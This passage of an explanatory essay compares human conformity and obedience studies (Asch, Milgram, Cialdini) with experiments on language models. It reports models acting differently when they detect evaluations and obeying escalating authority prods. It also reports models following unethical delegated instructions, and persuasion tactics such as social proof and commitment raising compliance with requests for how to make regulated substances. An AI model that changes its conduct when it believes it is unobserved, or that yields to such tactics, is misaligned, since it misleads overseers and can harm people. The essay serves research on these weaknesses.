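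This matches the direction of a 1990 human experiment, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. The repeated answer was the same in every condition, so repetition can't explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues think the models picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. If so, the behaviour is social in origin even though the model has no group membership to lose. It is also fairly easy to suppress, since asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to the unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the labels' effect.

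One ally who gives the correct answer cuts people's errors by about three quarters, but left the models' average conformity rate almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally. In the smaller models, most of the drop came only as the correct answers approached or reached a majority of the seven, which is closer to counting votes than to noticing that the group disagrees. A Blue model followed a Blue majority more often when a member of Group Green gave the correct answer (22.5%) than when nobody dissented (16.4%).

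*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tested more directly whether models conform to fit in, by using a choice with no correct answer. The prompt placed the model in a meeting of 20 people who had to display either a banana or an apple. It gave the model a private preference for one fruit, stated that several other people preferred the other fruit, and asked for a vote. Four models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 was not one of them, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B responded to neither change.

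Making a ballot public gives no information about which fruit looks better, so informational influence can't explain these results. But the model loses nothing by giving in when neither answer is wrong, and a sentence about being evaluated is a strong hint about how the character in the scenario should behave. The model may be playing a cautious employee, in which case the result shows that it can reproduce how people behave under normative pressure, not that it is under such pressure itself.

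### Acting out a famous experiment

Asch similarly suspected that human subjects in earlier studies had given "answers which they thought good subjects were expected to give", and some of his own subjects yielded so as "not to spoil your results". The problem is worse with language models, because their training text describes his experiment and its results.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used the PsyAgentBench benchmark to test whether this knowledge affects the results. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the model replied. The prompt described the exercise either as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or as a routine group task. The model either compared lines, as in the textbook version, or matched strings of symbols in an invented equivalent. Each figure in the table comes from about 120 trials.

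| Model | Lines, experiment unnamed | Lines, experiment named | Symbols, experiment unnamed | Symbols, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

None of the three models conformed to the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it made no difference to the Llama models but greatly increased conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When that model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it had not simply misjudged the lines.

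This looks like acting, but the model wasn't reproducing Asch's data. His subjects resisted on nearly two thirds of the rounds, so an accurate imitation would mostly have resisted too. The model's conformity rate of 83.3% was closer to the popular moral of the experiment, that people follow the crowd. The word "conformity" in the prompt may also have worked as an instruction. Bose proposes giving the model the same task under the name of a different experiment, which could help to separate these explanations, but hasn't run this test yet.

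Training on descriptions of an experiment isn't enough to make a model behave like its participants. The Llama models were very probably trained on descriptions of Asch's work as well. Naming the experiment also had no effect when gpt-oss-120B was tested for the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. But it had a large effect on a test of framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are presented as gains or losses.

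The best evidence that models recall Asch's experiment in particular comes from Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama conformed on 46.2% of the line trials but only 3.8% of the symbol trials. A general tendency to agree with the group should have affected both tasks. Under the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 96.7% of the line trials and 85.8% of the symbol trials, so its behaviour depended much less on the familiar line task.

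Models often recognise tests, and naming the experiment is an extreme case of this. Bose cites research, including work by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which reasoning models detected evaluations and changed their behaviour. The models refused more often when a prompt seemed to be an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when a scenario seemed unreal. This affects measurements of jailbreaks as well as conformity. A model that treats a test as fiction may give an answer it would refuse to give a real user, which would make an attack look more effective than it is.

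But recognition probably doesn't explain most of the conformity that other researchers have found. gpt-oss-120B never conformed on the unnamed line task, even though that task is a textbook version of the experiment. Hu and Qu's models abandoned their answers just as readily when the lines came from a corrupted log, which doesn't resemble any famous experiment.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

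The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, show how much conformity depends on the test. The model never conformed in Bose's unnamed line task. In the line task of Soffer and colleagues, it conformed more than 32% of the time, as did the other four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. When Hu and Qu attributed a wrong answer to six numbered people, it gave up 77.8% of its correct answers.

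The two line tasks probably gave different results because one was harder. Bose's prompts seem to have given the lengths as numbers, since one reply mentioned a line of "15 units", so the model only had to compare them. Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, which language models are bad at counting. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters got only 70% of these questions right when answering alone. Soffer and colleagues excluded questions that a model had first got wrong, but with three options an unsure model will often be right by luck. Across their nine tasks, models tended to conform most on those that other models found hardest, which fits the evidence that uncertainty makes models easier to lead.

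Difficulty explains Hu and Qu's much higher rates less well. The three models tested in both studies each conformed at most 16.9% of the time on average in Soffer and colleagues' unlabelled condition, but they gave up between 48.5% and 77.8% of their correct answers in Hu and Qu's test with numbered people. One difference is that Hu and Qu left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked again, while Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation.

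People conform less when they commit to an answer first. When Deutsch and Gerard's students behind partitions wrote down their judgement before seeing the others', their errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. But models conformed more in the test that began with a commitment. Perhaps a second request implies that the first answer was wrong, and the inserted lines then supply a replacement. A request to double-check had little effect by itself in the multiple-choice test, so the effect would have to come from the request and the inserted lines together. The studies also used different questions and wording, and nobody has yet varied the first answer alone.

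Earlier benchmarks that found strong conformity mostly used hard questions. Soffer and colleagues describe BenchForm, a 2025 benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, on which a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters stayed independent 19.6% of the time and a 72-billion-parameter version did so 57.6% of the time. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that conformity rose as accuracy fell across 57 subjects (a correlation of −0.78). These results are compatible with the conformity rates of zero in Bose's study if models mainly follow a group when they are unsure. But according to Hu and Qu, no earlier benchmark tested the same repeated answer without attributing it to a speaker, so the high rates in those benchmarks don't establish that the influence was social.

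Newer and stronger models still conform in some circumstances. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*). They first had each model fill the gap 100 times to see which words it preferred. They then had it choose between two of these words and two that fit poorly, both with no other answers shown and after up to ten "participants" had all chosen the less preferred of its two words.

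One test asked GPT-6 Sol to choose an adjective for the view in a sentence about hikers drawn to a summit by stories of what they would see. The model always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when it answered alone, but it chose "spectacular" 99% of the time after two participants had done so. When the participants chose "obstructed", the model never chose that word, regardless of how many participants there were.

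The other results followed the same pattern. With ten participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if it was another of their own preferred words. The increase was 30 points for a close synonym they had never produced themselves, 24 for a word with a partly similar meaning, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Conformity grew with group size up to about five participants and then levelled off, much as in Asch's experiment. Unlike Asch's subjects, the models also conformed to a single participant, choosing that participant's word 22 points more often when it was another of their own preferred words.

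Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe adopting a word the model had never produced as closer to normative influence. The models never adopted very different words, which makes this doubtful. Asch found that some people still followed the group when its answer was wrong by seven inches, whereas these models followed it only when its word was at least a plausible fit, and choosing "spectacular" over "breathtaking" isn't a mistake. Every group condition also named participants, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have followed the word without them.

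The frontier results therefore don't contradict Bose's. A strong model may follow a group when choosing between acceptable answers and still ignore it when the group's answer is plainly wrong. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could exploit this by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few participants, but they didn't test such a series or any harmful request. Attackers use a related tactic, social proof, when they claim that most other people approve of answering a request. But a refusal usually depends on a rule rather than on which answer seems most plausible, so a model's readiness to swap one adjective for another is weak evidence about whether a group could persuade it not to refuse.

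## Obedience to authority, in people and in models

Participants in Asch's experiments judged lines on a card, and the group never told them what to do. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, replaced the group with one man in a lab coat who instructed participants to give electric shocks. Obeying him meant doing something harmful, so it resembles a jailbreak more closely than a witness's wrong answer does.

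Milgram ran his experiments in 1961 and 1962. Volunteers thought they were joining a study of memory and met an actor posing as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the actor the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher". The learner sat in the next room with electrodes on his arms while the teacher tested him on pairs of words. For every mistake, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, which were marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, though no current reached the learner.

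If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted replies, known as prods. The first and mildest was "Please continue." Next he said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that it was absolutely essential to continue, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

In the version Milgram published in 1963, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering. Of the 40 teachers, 26 pressed every switch. In a second version the learner also cried out in protest, and 25 of 40 pressed every switch. Psychiatrists who read a description of the procedure beforehand expected about one person in 800 to go that far.

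### Later replications

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a shortened version that stops after the tenth switch, at 150 volts. He found that 70% of people were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's study. Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues used a similar procedure in Poland in 2017, and 90% of 80 people pressed all ten switches.

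None of these figures is comparable to Milgram's 65%, because the shortened procedure ends a third of the way up the scale. The Polish researchers also removed the learner's demand to be let out, which comes at the tenth switch in Burger's version. The replications do show that most people still go along with the early part of the experiment.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested whether responsibility for the learner affects obedience. Milgram's "teachers" only examined the learner. In the new study, 40 people did the same, while another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner the material. Four examiners (10%) and nine teachers (22.5%) refused before completing all ten switches. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and a Bayesian analysis of the same outcome favoured no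 difference by about 7 to 1. Grzyb and Dolinski still think the effect is real, partly because the experimenter had to prod the teachers more often (p = 0.025). In Milgram's sessions, people who needed prodding were also the most likely to quit later. This makes their reading plausible, but the new sessions ended too early to test it.

### Twenty-one versions compared

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the famous result comes from the first few. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the 21 versions, 43.6% went to 450 volts. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 92.5% across versions.

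In a regression on features of the 21 versions, eight features independently predicted obedience. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, with an example version for each.

| Feature | Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| (For comparison) | Learner protests from the next room | 62.5% |
| Explicit direction | Teachers choose the shock level themselves | 2.5% |
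| Group pressure to disobey | Two other teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Closeness of the learner | Learner sits in the same room | 40% |
| | Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 30% |
| Indirect role | Teacher reads the questions while someone else presses the switches | 92.5% |
| Distance of the experimenter | Experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 22.5% |
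| Relationship | Learner is a friend or relative | 15% |
| Legitimacy of the authority | Experimenter leaves and a fellow volunteer sets the shock levels | 55% |
| Consistency of the authority | Two experimenters disagree about going on | 20% |

Surprisingly, obedience was higher when a fellow volunteer was in charge than when a scientist was, once the regression adjusted for the other features. *Meta-Milgram* warns that this result may be unreliable, because some of the features overlap and the authority's legitimacy had no detectable effect before the adjustment. But a scientist's status clearly mattered less than textbooks suggest. Moving the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport had no detectable effect after the same adjustment.

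Explicit direction mattered far more. Only one in 40 participants went to 450 volts when nobody told them to raise the shocks. This result counts against the idea that people were using the experiment as an excuse for cruelty.

Several of the eight features varied in only one version, so the regression can't separate the feature's effect from that of anything else unique to that version. The figure for friends and relatives comes from three people out of 20. The experimenter also often went beyond the four prods on the tape recordings, so the versions were less uniform than the coding implies.

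### Why people carried on

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the agentic state. People normally direct their own actions, but under an authority they may come to see themselves as the instrument of someone else's wishes and stop feeling fully responsible. This account fits the high obedience rate in the version where someone else pressed the switches. It fits less well with Milgram's finding that, when asked to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves, participants who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that participants may have judged themselves more harshly afterwards than they did during the experiment.

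A second explanation is gradual escalation. The first shock is barely noticeable, and each one is only 15 volts stronger than the last. Someone who has just pressed the switch for 210 volts has no obvious reason to refuse at 225, and refusing would raise the question of why they hadn't stopped before. All the standard versions escalate this way, so comparing them can't show how much the escalation contributes. The version in which teachers chose the level suggests that being able to increase the shock in small steps is not enough to bring people to the maximum if nobody tells them to keep going.

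Other researchers emphasise the awkwardness of refusing someone to their face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis by Künstler (2024), which found that an average of 54.6% of people obeyed to the end in versions of the experiment where stopping meant an open clash with the experimenter, and 11.3% in versions where it didn't. This awkwardness resembles the wish to avoid confrontation that Gudjonsson's compliance scale measures. However, some versions that removed the clash also removed the order to continue, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

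The most direct challenge to Milgram is engaged followership, a theory by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who is first author of *Meta-Milgram*). According to this theory, participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and thought they were helping a worthwhile cause. Medical Xpress (2014) reported on *Happy to have been of service*, an analysis of Yale's archive and one of the main papers behind the theory.

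The best-known evidence that people were not simply obeying orders comes from the experimenter's prods. The three milder prods usually got people to continue, but the fourth, the only one that was plainly an order, always led to refusal. In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, the psychologist David Kaposi describes the same pattern on tapes of 140 sessions. "Please continue" was by far the most common prod and almost always succeeded. People tended to leave when the experimenter argued with them, and they also left once they found him rude.

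The fixed order of the prods weakens this evidence. The experimenter gave the fourth only to people who had already resisted three times, and they were the most likely to quit whatever he said next. In 2014, Alexander Haslam and colleagues avoided this problem with an online task in which each person received only one of the prods, and the outright order was again the least effective. But as Grzyb and Dolinski point out, nobody in that task was harming anyone or facing a real authority.

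Grzyb and Dolinski also argue that a polite request from a professor works as an order, and that the fourth prod failed because it contradicted a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. Their own participants had received that promise at least three times. Milgram's participants probably hadn't heard it as clearly, since *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) lists the lack of a clear right to withdraw among the standard ethical criticisms of his work.

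Two other findings count against engaged followership. In one of the versions with the highest obedience, experts judged that participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, which should have led to many refusals if the theory is right. In a 2025 study, Grzyb and colleagues described the experiment to participants as a commercial marketing test, and people obeyed just as much as when they thought it served science. Perhaps people can identify with a marketing project too, but if the theory allows for this, it would be hard to refute.

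No single explanation accounts for all eight features. The evidence best fits a conflict in which people want neither to hurt the learner nor to defy the experimenter, and each feature makes one of these harder to do. On this view, a blunt order can backfire because it makes defiance easier to justify.

### Whether they believed in the shocks

All of these explanations assume that participants thought they were hurting someone, but many may not have. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared how strongly participants believed the shocks were real with the level of shock they gave. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed that they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. According to PsyPost,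 most of the obedient participants also explained in recordings that they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed.

If disbelief made people more willing to obey, Milgram overestimated how many people will knowingly shock a stranger when told to. But obedience may instead have led people to report disbelief, since someone who has just gone to 450 volts has a strong motive to say they never believed the shocks were real. In the Polish studies, Grzyb and Dolinski report that none of their 80 participants doubted the shocks, and most still pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Disbelief therefore can't explain why people go that far, though it may explain some of the obedience Milgram saw at 400.

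A related question is whether the obedient participants believed in the experiment itself. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a paper in *Political Psychology* for which Kaposi and David Sumeghy recoded recordings of 136 sessions. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the people who went to 450 volts followed this procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. He couldn't have heard it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock.

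This is hard to reconcile with devotion to science, because a person who cared about the memory study would have wanted the learner to hear the questions. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of obedience, because these people regularly neglected the experimenter's other instructions and reliably obeyed only the one to press the switch.

People who quit broke the procedure less often than obedient participants, in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. Kaposi and Sumeghy regard this difference as important, but part of it may come from timing. Violations were rare early on, rose as the learner's protests grew, and stayed high after the learner fell silent. Only obedient participants reached that last stage, so their average includes more of the period when violations were common. We also can't tell from the recordings whether people rushed the questions out of stress, forgetfulness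 or a wish to get it over with.

### Models in the teacher's seat

In the first simulations, Aher and colleagues had GPT models continue a written record of how a participant, such as "Ms. Wagner", behaved in Milgram's laboratory, while a program supplied the experimenter's and learner's parts. With the largest model, 75 of 100 simulated participants went to the end, which is compatible with Milgram's 26 of 40, given how few people he tested. The models had almost certainly been trained on accounts of Milgram's experiment, so the researchers also wrote a new scenario with the same structure.

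*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) used a similar story to examine how a character's personality affects the point at which it withdraws. Both studies measure how well a model can predict or imitate people. A model that writes a story in which Ms. Wagner presses the switch hasn't followed a harmful order itself.

A larger experiment from May 2026 gave the teacher's role to the model directly. Two researchers tested 11 open models, with fixed scripts for the experimenter and the learner. The model had to begin each reply with a word for pressing the button or for refusing, and could then add a comment. The buttons ran from 1 to 12. A refusal triggered the next of five prods, and the trial ended if the model refused again after all five had been used up. The researchers varied three things:

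- whether the model's earlier comments stayed in the conversation or a program deleted them, leaving only the record of presses and refusals;
- whether the last prod was Milgram's "no other choice" or a threat to shut the model down;
- whether the program inserted a press on every second shock, as if the model had chosen it.

The experiment had eight conditions, with 30 trials per model in each, for a total of 2,640 runs. On average, models reached the last button in 10.68 of 30 trials when the program deleted their comments and in 7.50 when it kept them. Across both settings, they reached it in about 30% of runs, less than half the rate in Milgram's best-known versions.

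Results differed greatly between models. Gemma 3n, a small Google model, and LFM2-24B, from Liquid AI, reached the last button in nearly every trial under almost all conditions. MiniMax-M2.5 reached it once in 240 trials, and Kimi-K2.5 never did. Every time Kimi ended a trial, it had resisted all five prods. Milgram's participants also differed from one another, but here the choice of model affected the results far more than anything the experimenter did.

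The effect of deleting comments is the most useful result. The researchers did no significance tests, but with 1,320 runs on each side of the comparison, the gap is too large to be due to chance within these 11 models. The effect may not apply to other models, since DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small showed the biggest differences in how far they went.

The researchers suggest that keeping the comments helps because a model can reread its hesitations and take them into account. Repetition may also contribute. They propose it as a possible cause of obedience in general, since a model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. Without the comments, the conversation is mostly identical presses, and another press is the obvious continuation. Deleting the comments both removes the objections and makes the record more uniform, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The researchers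 propose hiding the model's past actions as well, which should reduce obedience if repetition is the cause, but they haven't done this yet.

The inserted presses provide some further support for the role of repetition. Models reached the last button more often when the program made some of the presses for them, and they first refused at button 9.05 on average instead of 7.50. Most of that delay is expected, because a model that answers only every second time has fewer chances to refuse. The researchers attribute about half a button to a real change in behaviour. Huang and Zhang found a similar effect on moral judgements, where models contradicted a planted verdict less often when it appeared in their own earlier turn.

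Threatening to shut the model down made the least difference of the three. MiniMax-M2.5 even seemed to refuse sooner under the threat, much as Milgram's participants left when the experimenter became rude. This result comes from only one model, and nobody has yet tested the prods on models in random order.

### What the model experiment can't settle

Every condition in the experiment includes an authority. A model might press 12 numbered buttons just as readily if a fellow volunteer suggested it, or if the instructions listed the buttons as steps in a task. Without a matched control of this kind, the results measure how far models go in this scenario but not how much of their compliance is due to the experimenter.

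Refusals also sometimes failed for a technical reason. If a reply didn't follow the required format, the program discarded it and asked again, up to ten times. The OpenAI models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b often broke the format, apparently when they were trying to refuse. Suppose that on each attempt a model presses with probability *c* and refuses in the correct format with probability *r*, and that everything else leads to another attempt. The chance that the model ends up pressing is then approximately

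$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{c}{c + r}$$

A model that tries to refuse 80% of the time, but formats only a quarter of those refusals correctly, has *c* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.2, so it ends up pressing half the time. This could matter a great deal for gpt-oss-120b, because between 33% and 62% of its replies were malformed across conditions. The researchers haven't checked how many of those replies were refusals. The problem would be just as serious in ordinary software that retries a model's answer until it fits a template.

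Other limits make comparison with people difficult. The models had 12 levels to Milgram's 30 (the researchers give his number as 20), which could make the escalation less gradual but also leaves fewer chances to refuse. All the models were open and ran with content filtering off, so the results may not apply to the leading closed systems. The researchers also describe models that expressed distress while they kept pressing, but they haven't counted how often.

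It is even harder to judge whether a model believes the shocks are real than it was with Milgram's volunteers. The learner is a few lines of text, and a model that recognises the experiment or treats it as fiction may give stronger shocks than it would to a real person.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by giving people and models the same kind of job. Participants instructed either a human or a language model to do a task in which cheating paid. The models were far more likely than the human agents to follow fully unethical instructions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, the models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which are now old. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance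 with unethical instructions but usually didn't eliminate it.

The models in that experiment cheated because someone asked them to. Nobody insisted or escalated the request, so a theory of pressure has little to explain. A person who gets the same request has a reputation and a conscience to consider, while a model has been rewarded in training for doing what the user wants. It may therefore obey a user who has no other authority.

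### Authority by design

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, whereas nobody designed people to obey an experimenter in a lab coat. A chatbot's conversation usually starts with a system message, in which the business running it sets the rules. The user's messages come next, and the model may also read text from tools, such as web pages or the output of other programs. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes some jailbreaks as failures to apply this ranking, in which the model follows a user's instruction that conflicts with one of higher priority.

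A model that obeys its system message over the user's objections is usually working as intended. Deference to authority is a flaw only if the authority is false or the instruction is harmful.

The ranking also reverses the roles in Milgram's experiment. His participants had to disobey an authority to avoid doing harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request is obeying its developer, and one that gives in to a jailbreak is disobeying its developer to please a user. The closest human comparison is the version in which one experimenter told the participant to stop and another said to go on. Only 4 of 20 people continued to the final shock. If models behaved similarly, they would nearly always follow the instruction to stop.

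Experiments on conflicting instructions suggest that models are much less reliable, at least when nothing harmful is involved. In a typical test, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reproduces, the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user requests fewer than five. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models followed such instructions 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when given only one of them. When the two conflicted, GPT-4o followed the system message in 40.8% of cases on average, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in only 16.4%. The smaller GPT-4o mini did slightly better than GPT-4o, so more capable models weren't always better at putting the system message first.

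The figures show that putting an instruction in the system message wasn't enough to give it authority. They don't measure how often models would abandon a safety rule, because these models predate much of the training aimed at this problem, and a sensible assistant might let the user decide how long a blog post should be.

The same researchers also put both conflicting instructions in a single user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to most experts and the other to a minority. The formal ranking of messages does not apply within a single message, so any preference must come from the social labels. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) summarises the results as showing that models often ignore the rule that the system message comes first, yet strongly obey cues such as authority and consensus.

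Zeng then looked for the two kinds of conflict in a model's activations and found them in distinct regions. The signal was stronger for conflicts between system and user, but the model resolved conflicts consistently only when the cues were social. This suggests that models learned social deference from human writing and the formal ranking from later training, and that the ranking hasn't replaced the deference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a signal that researchers can read from the activations doesn't necessarily drive the model's answer.

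### Status or instruction?

A label such as "the CEO requires" contains both a rank and a demand. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the demand matters more. In a pilot study, the researchers gave models descriptions of credentials and expertise like those used in human experiments. The difference in influence between high and low status was only 6% and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The effect was much greater in the main experiment, where they told one model outright that it was the junior trainee and should give its senior partner's judgement significant weight.

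The paper concludes that models respond to instructions about whom to follow but largely miss the implicit signs that people use to infer status. The comparison is between two separate studies, so other differences between them could have contributed. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it appears, because explicit direction was the strongest of the eight features in Milgram's experiments, while the prestige of the setting and the scientist's legitimacy did little or nothing to increase obedience.

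Status can also affect whether models comply with harmful requests. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one model ask another, of higher or lower status, for something it should refuse. Models complied more often when the requester had higher status. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, and the judge counted any degree of help as compliance. The result supports an effect in the same direction as in humans, but it is weak evidence about dangerous instructions.

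### Which of the eight features researchers have tested on models

Most of the features that affected people's obedience in Milgram's experiments have apparently not been tested in models in any published study. The existing tests usually involve harmless tasks.

| Feature in people | Nearest test on models |
|---|---|
| Explicit direction | Status descriptions against explicit instructions to defer; no version in which the model chooses the shock level |
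| Group pressure to disobey | Allies who give the right answer to a factual question; none who refuse a harmful order |
| Closeness of the learner | None known |
| Indirect role | None known |
| Distance of the experimenter | None known |
| Relationship with the learner | None known |
| Legitimacy of the authority | Chief executive against intern; higher-status against lower-status requester |
| Consistency of the authority | System message against user, mostly on matters of format |

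The missing test of explicit direction would be easy to run. Researchers could let a model choose the shock level after each mistake, as Milgram did with 40 people, and see whether it keeps to low shocks. A model that raised the level without orders would be following the pattern of the task rather than the experimenter.

**Group pressure to disobey.** When two other people rebelled, only 10% of human participants obeyed fully. The evidence on models gives little reason to expect a similar effect, because a single ally barely reduced conformity in the experiments of Soffer and colleagues. But those experiments concerned a factual answer. Seeing two other assistants refuse might trigger a model's own training to refuse, and would also add refusals to the text it is continuing. Either mechanism would predict a large effect.

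**Closeness and relationship.** A model can't be physically close to a victim, so researchers would have to vary how vividly the text describes the victim, or whether the victim is the user. If models respond as people do, they should protect a named, described person more than "the learner". A longer description also adds more words about harm, so a fair test would need an equally long description of something irrelevant.

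**Distance of the experimenter.** Far fewer people continued to the final shock when the experimenter had left the room, perhaps because they no longer had to defy him to his face. A model has no face-to-face confrontation to avoid. The closest equivalent may be to compare an instruction given once at the start with one repeated before every step, but repetition alone can change what a model does.

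The **indirect role** is the gap that matters most in practice. In the version of Milgram's obedience experiment where somebody else pressed the shock switches, 37 of 40 participants continued to the end, more than in any other version. Models increasingly work in teams where one plans, another writes the code and a third runs it, so a model can contribute to a harmful task without carrying out the final step. If models resemble people here, a test that asks a single model to do the whole task would make the team look safer than it is.

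## Persuasion principles and two-step requests

Fundraisers, salespeople and most chatbot users can't give orders as Milgram's experimenter did, so they have to persuade. The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped the common methods of persuasion into seven principles, each supported by experiments on people. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1966 experiment in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a doctor.

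Cialdini also co-authored the 2026 study of 126,000 conversations, which tested all seven principles on language models. Meincke and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three models reasoned in writing before they answered. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every prompt 500 times for each combination of model and substance.

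| Principle | People are more likely to agree when | Compliance rate, control | Compliance rate, with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | an expert or official backs the request | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | agreeing fits what they have already said or done | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | they like the person asking, perhaps after a compliment | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | the person asking has done them a favour | 24% | 31% |
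| Scarcity | time or supply is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | many people like them do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | the person asking belongs to their family or group | 23% | 45% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes these rates as compliance "in some capacity", so they include answers that left out key details. Compliance increased for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

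The effect was much larger in the team's 2025 pilot, which tested an older and smaller model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug, and the principles raised its compliance rate from 33% to 72%. The increase shrank to 28 percentage points when they included more insults and drugs. They also tried the same prompts on the larger GPT-4o. In 12 of 49 combinations of request and principle, it always complied with the control prompt, and in 10 it never complied with either the control or the persuasion prompt. In the other 27, the principles raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

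### How human is the response?

Meincke and colleagues call models "parahuman", meaning that the models act as if they had human motives despite lacking human biology and experience. They conclude that susceptibility to persuasion is a durable property of language models. They also think it lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because it persisted in models that reason before answering. But they didn't run the same models with reasoning switched off, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning reduced that susceptibility.

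The best evidence for the claim comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in who is asking. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a test in which Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the request came from a stranger and 66% when it came from "your sister". Neither prompt contains an answer for the model to copy, so the repetition that explained most of the conformity in Hu and Qu's experiments can't explain this gap. But both prompts cast the model as a character in a short scene, so it may have been writing what a student would plausibly say to a sister, or treating a relative as less likely to misuse the information.

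A bigger problem is that differences in neutral wording also had large effects. The seven control prompts asked for the same six substances without persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57% across them. That range is more than twice the average effect of the persuasion principles.

In an extreme example from the pilot, GPT-4o mini explained how to make one drug 0.7% of the time when the user just asked, and 99.9% of the time when the user first remarked on how impressive humans are and then asked for a favour. This second prompt was the control for liking, and praising the model instead of humanity made no difference (99.6%). If the researchers had compared the flattering prompt with the plain request, they would have reported that flattery raised compliance by 99 points.

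None of the 21 combinations showed a decrease in compliance, though some should have if the principles were no different from arbitrary changes of wording. This consistent direction is better evidence that models are persuadable in a human way than a change in the compliance rate alone, which almost any sentence might cause.

That consistency is less impressive if the researchers adjusted the prompts until they worked. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models sometimes detect a persuasion tactic, and that "compliance rates plummet" when they do. For these models the researchers used subtler wording, such as hiding the time pressure in a long list of dull details. They consider the drop in compliance human-like too, because people also resist tactics they recognise. That's reasonable, but it makes the parahuman claim hard to test, because both a rise and a fall in compliance would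 fit it unless somebody predicts beforehand which prompts a model will recognise as persuasion.

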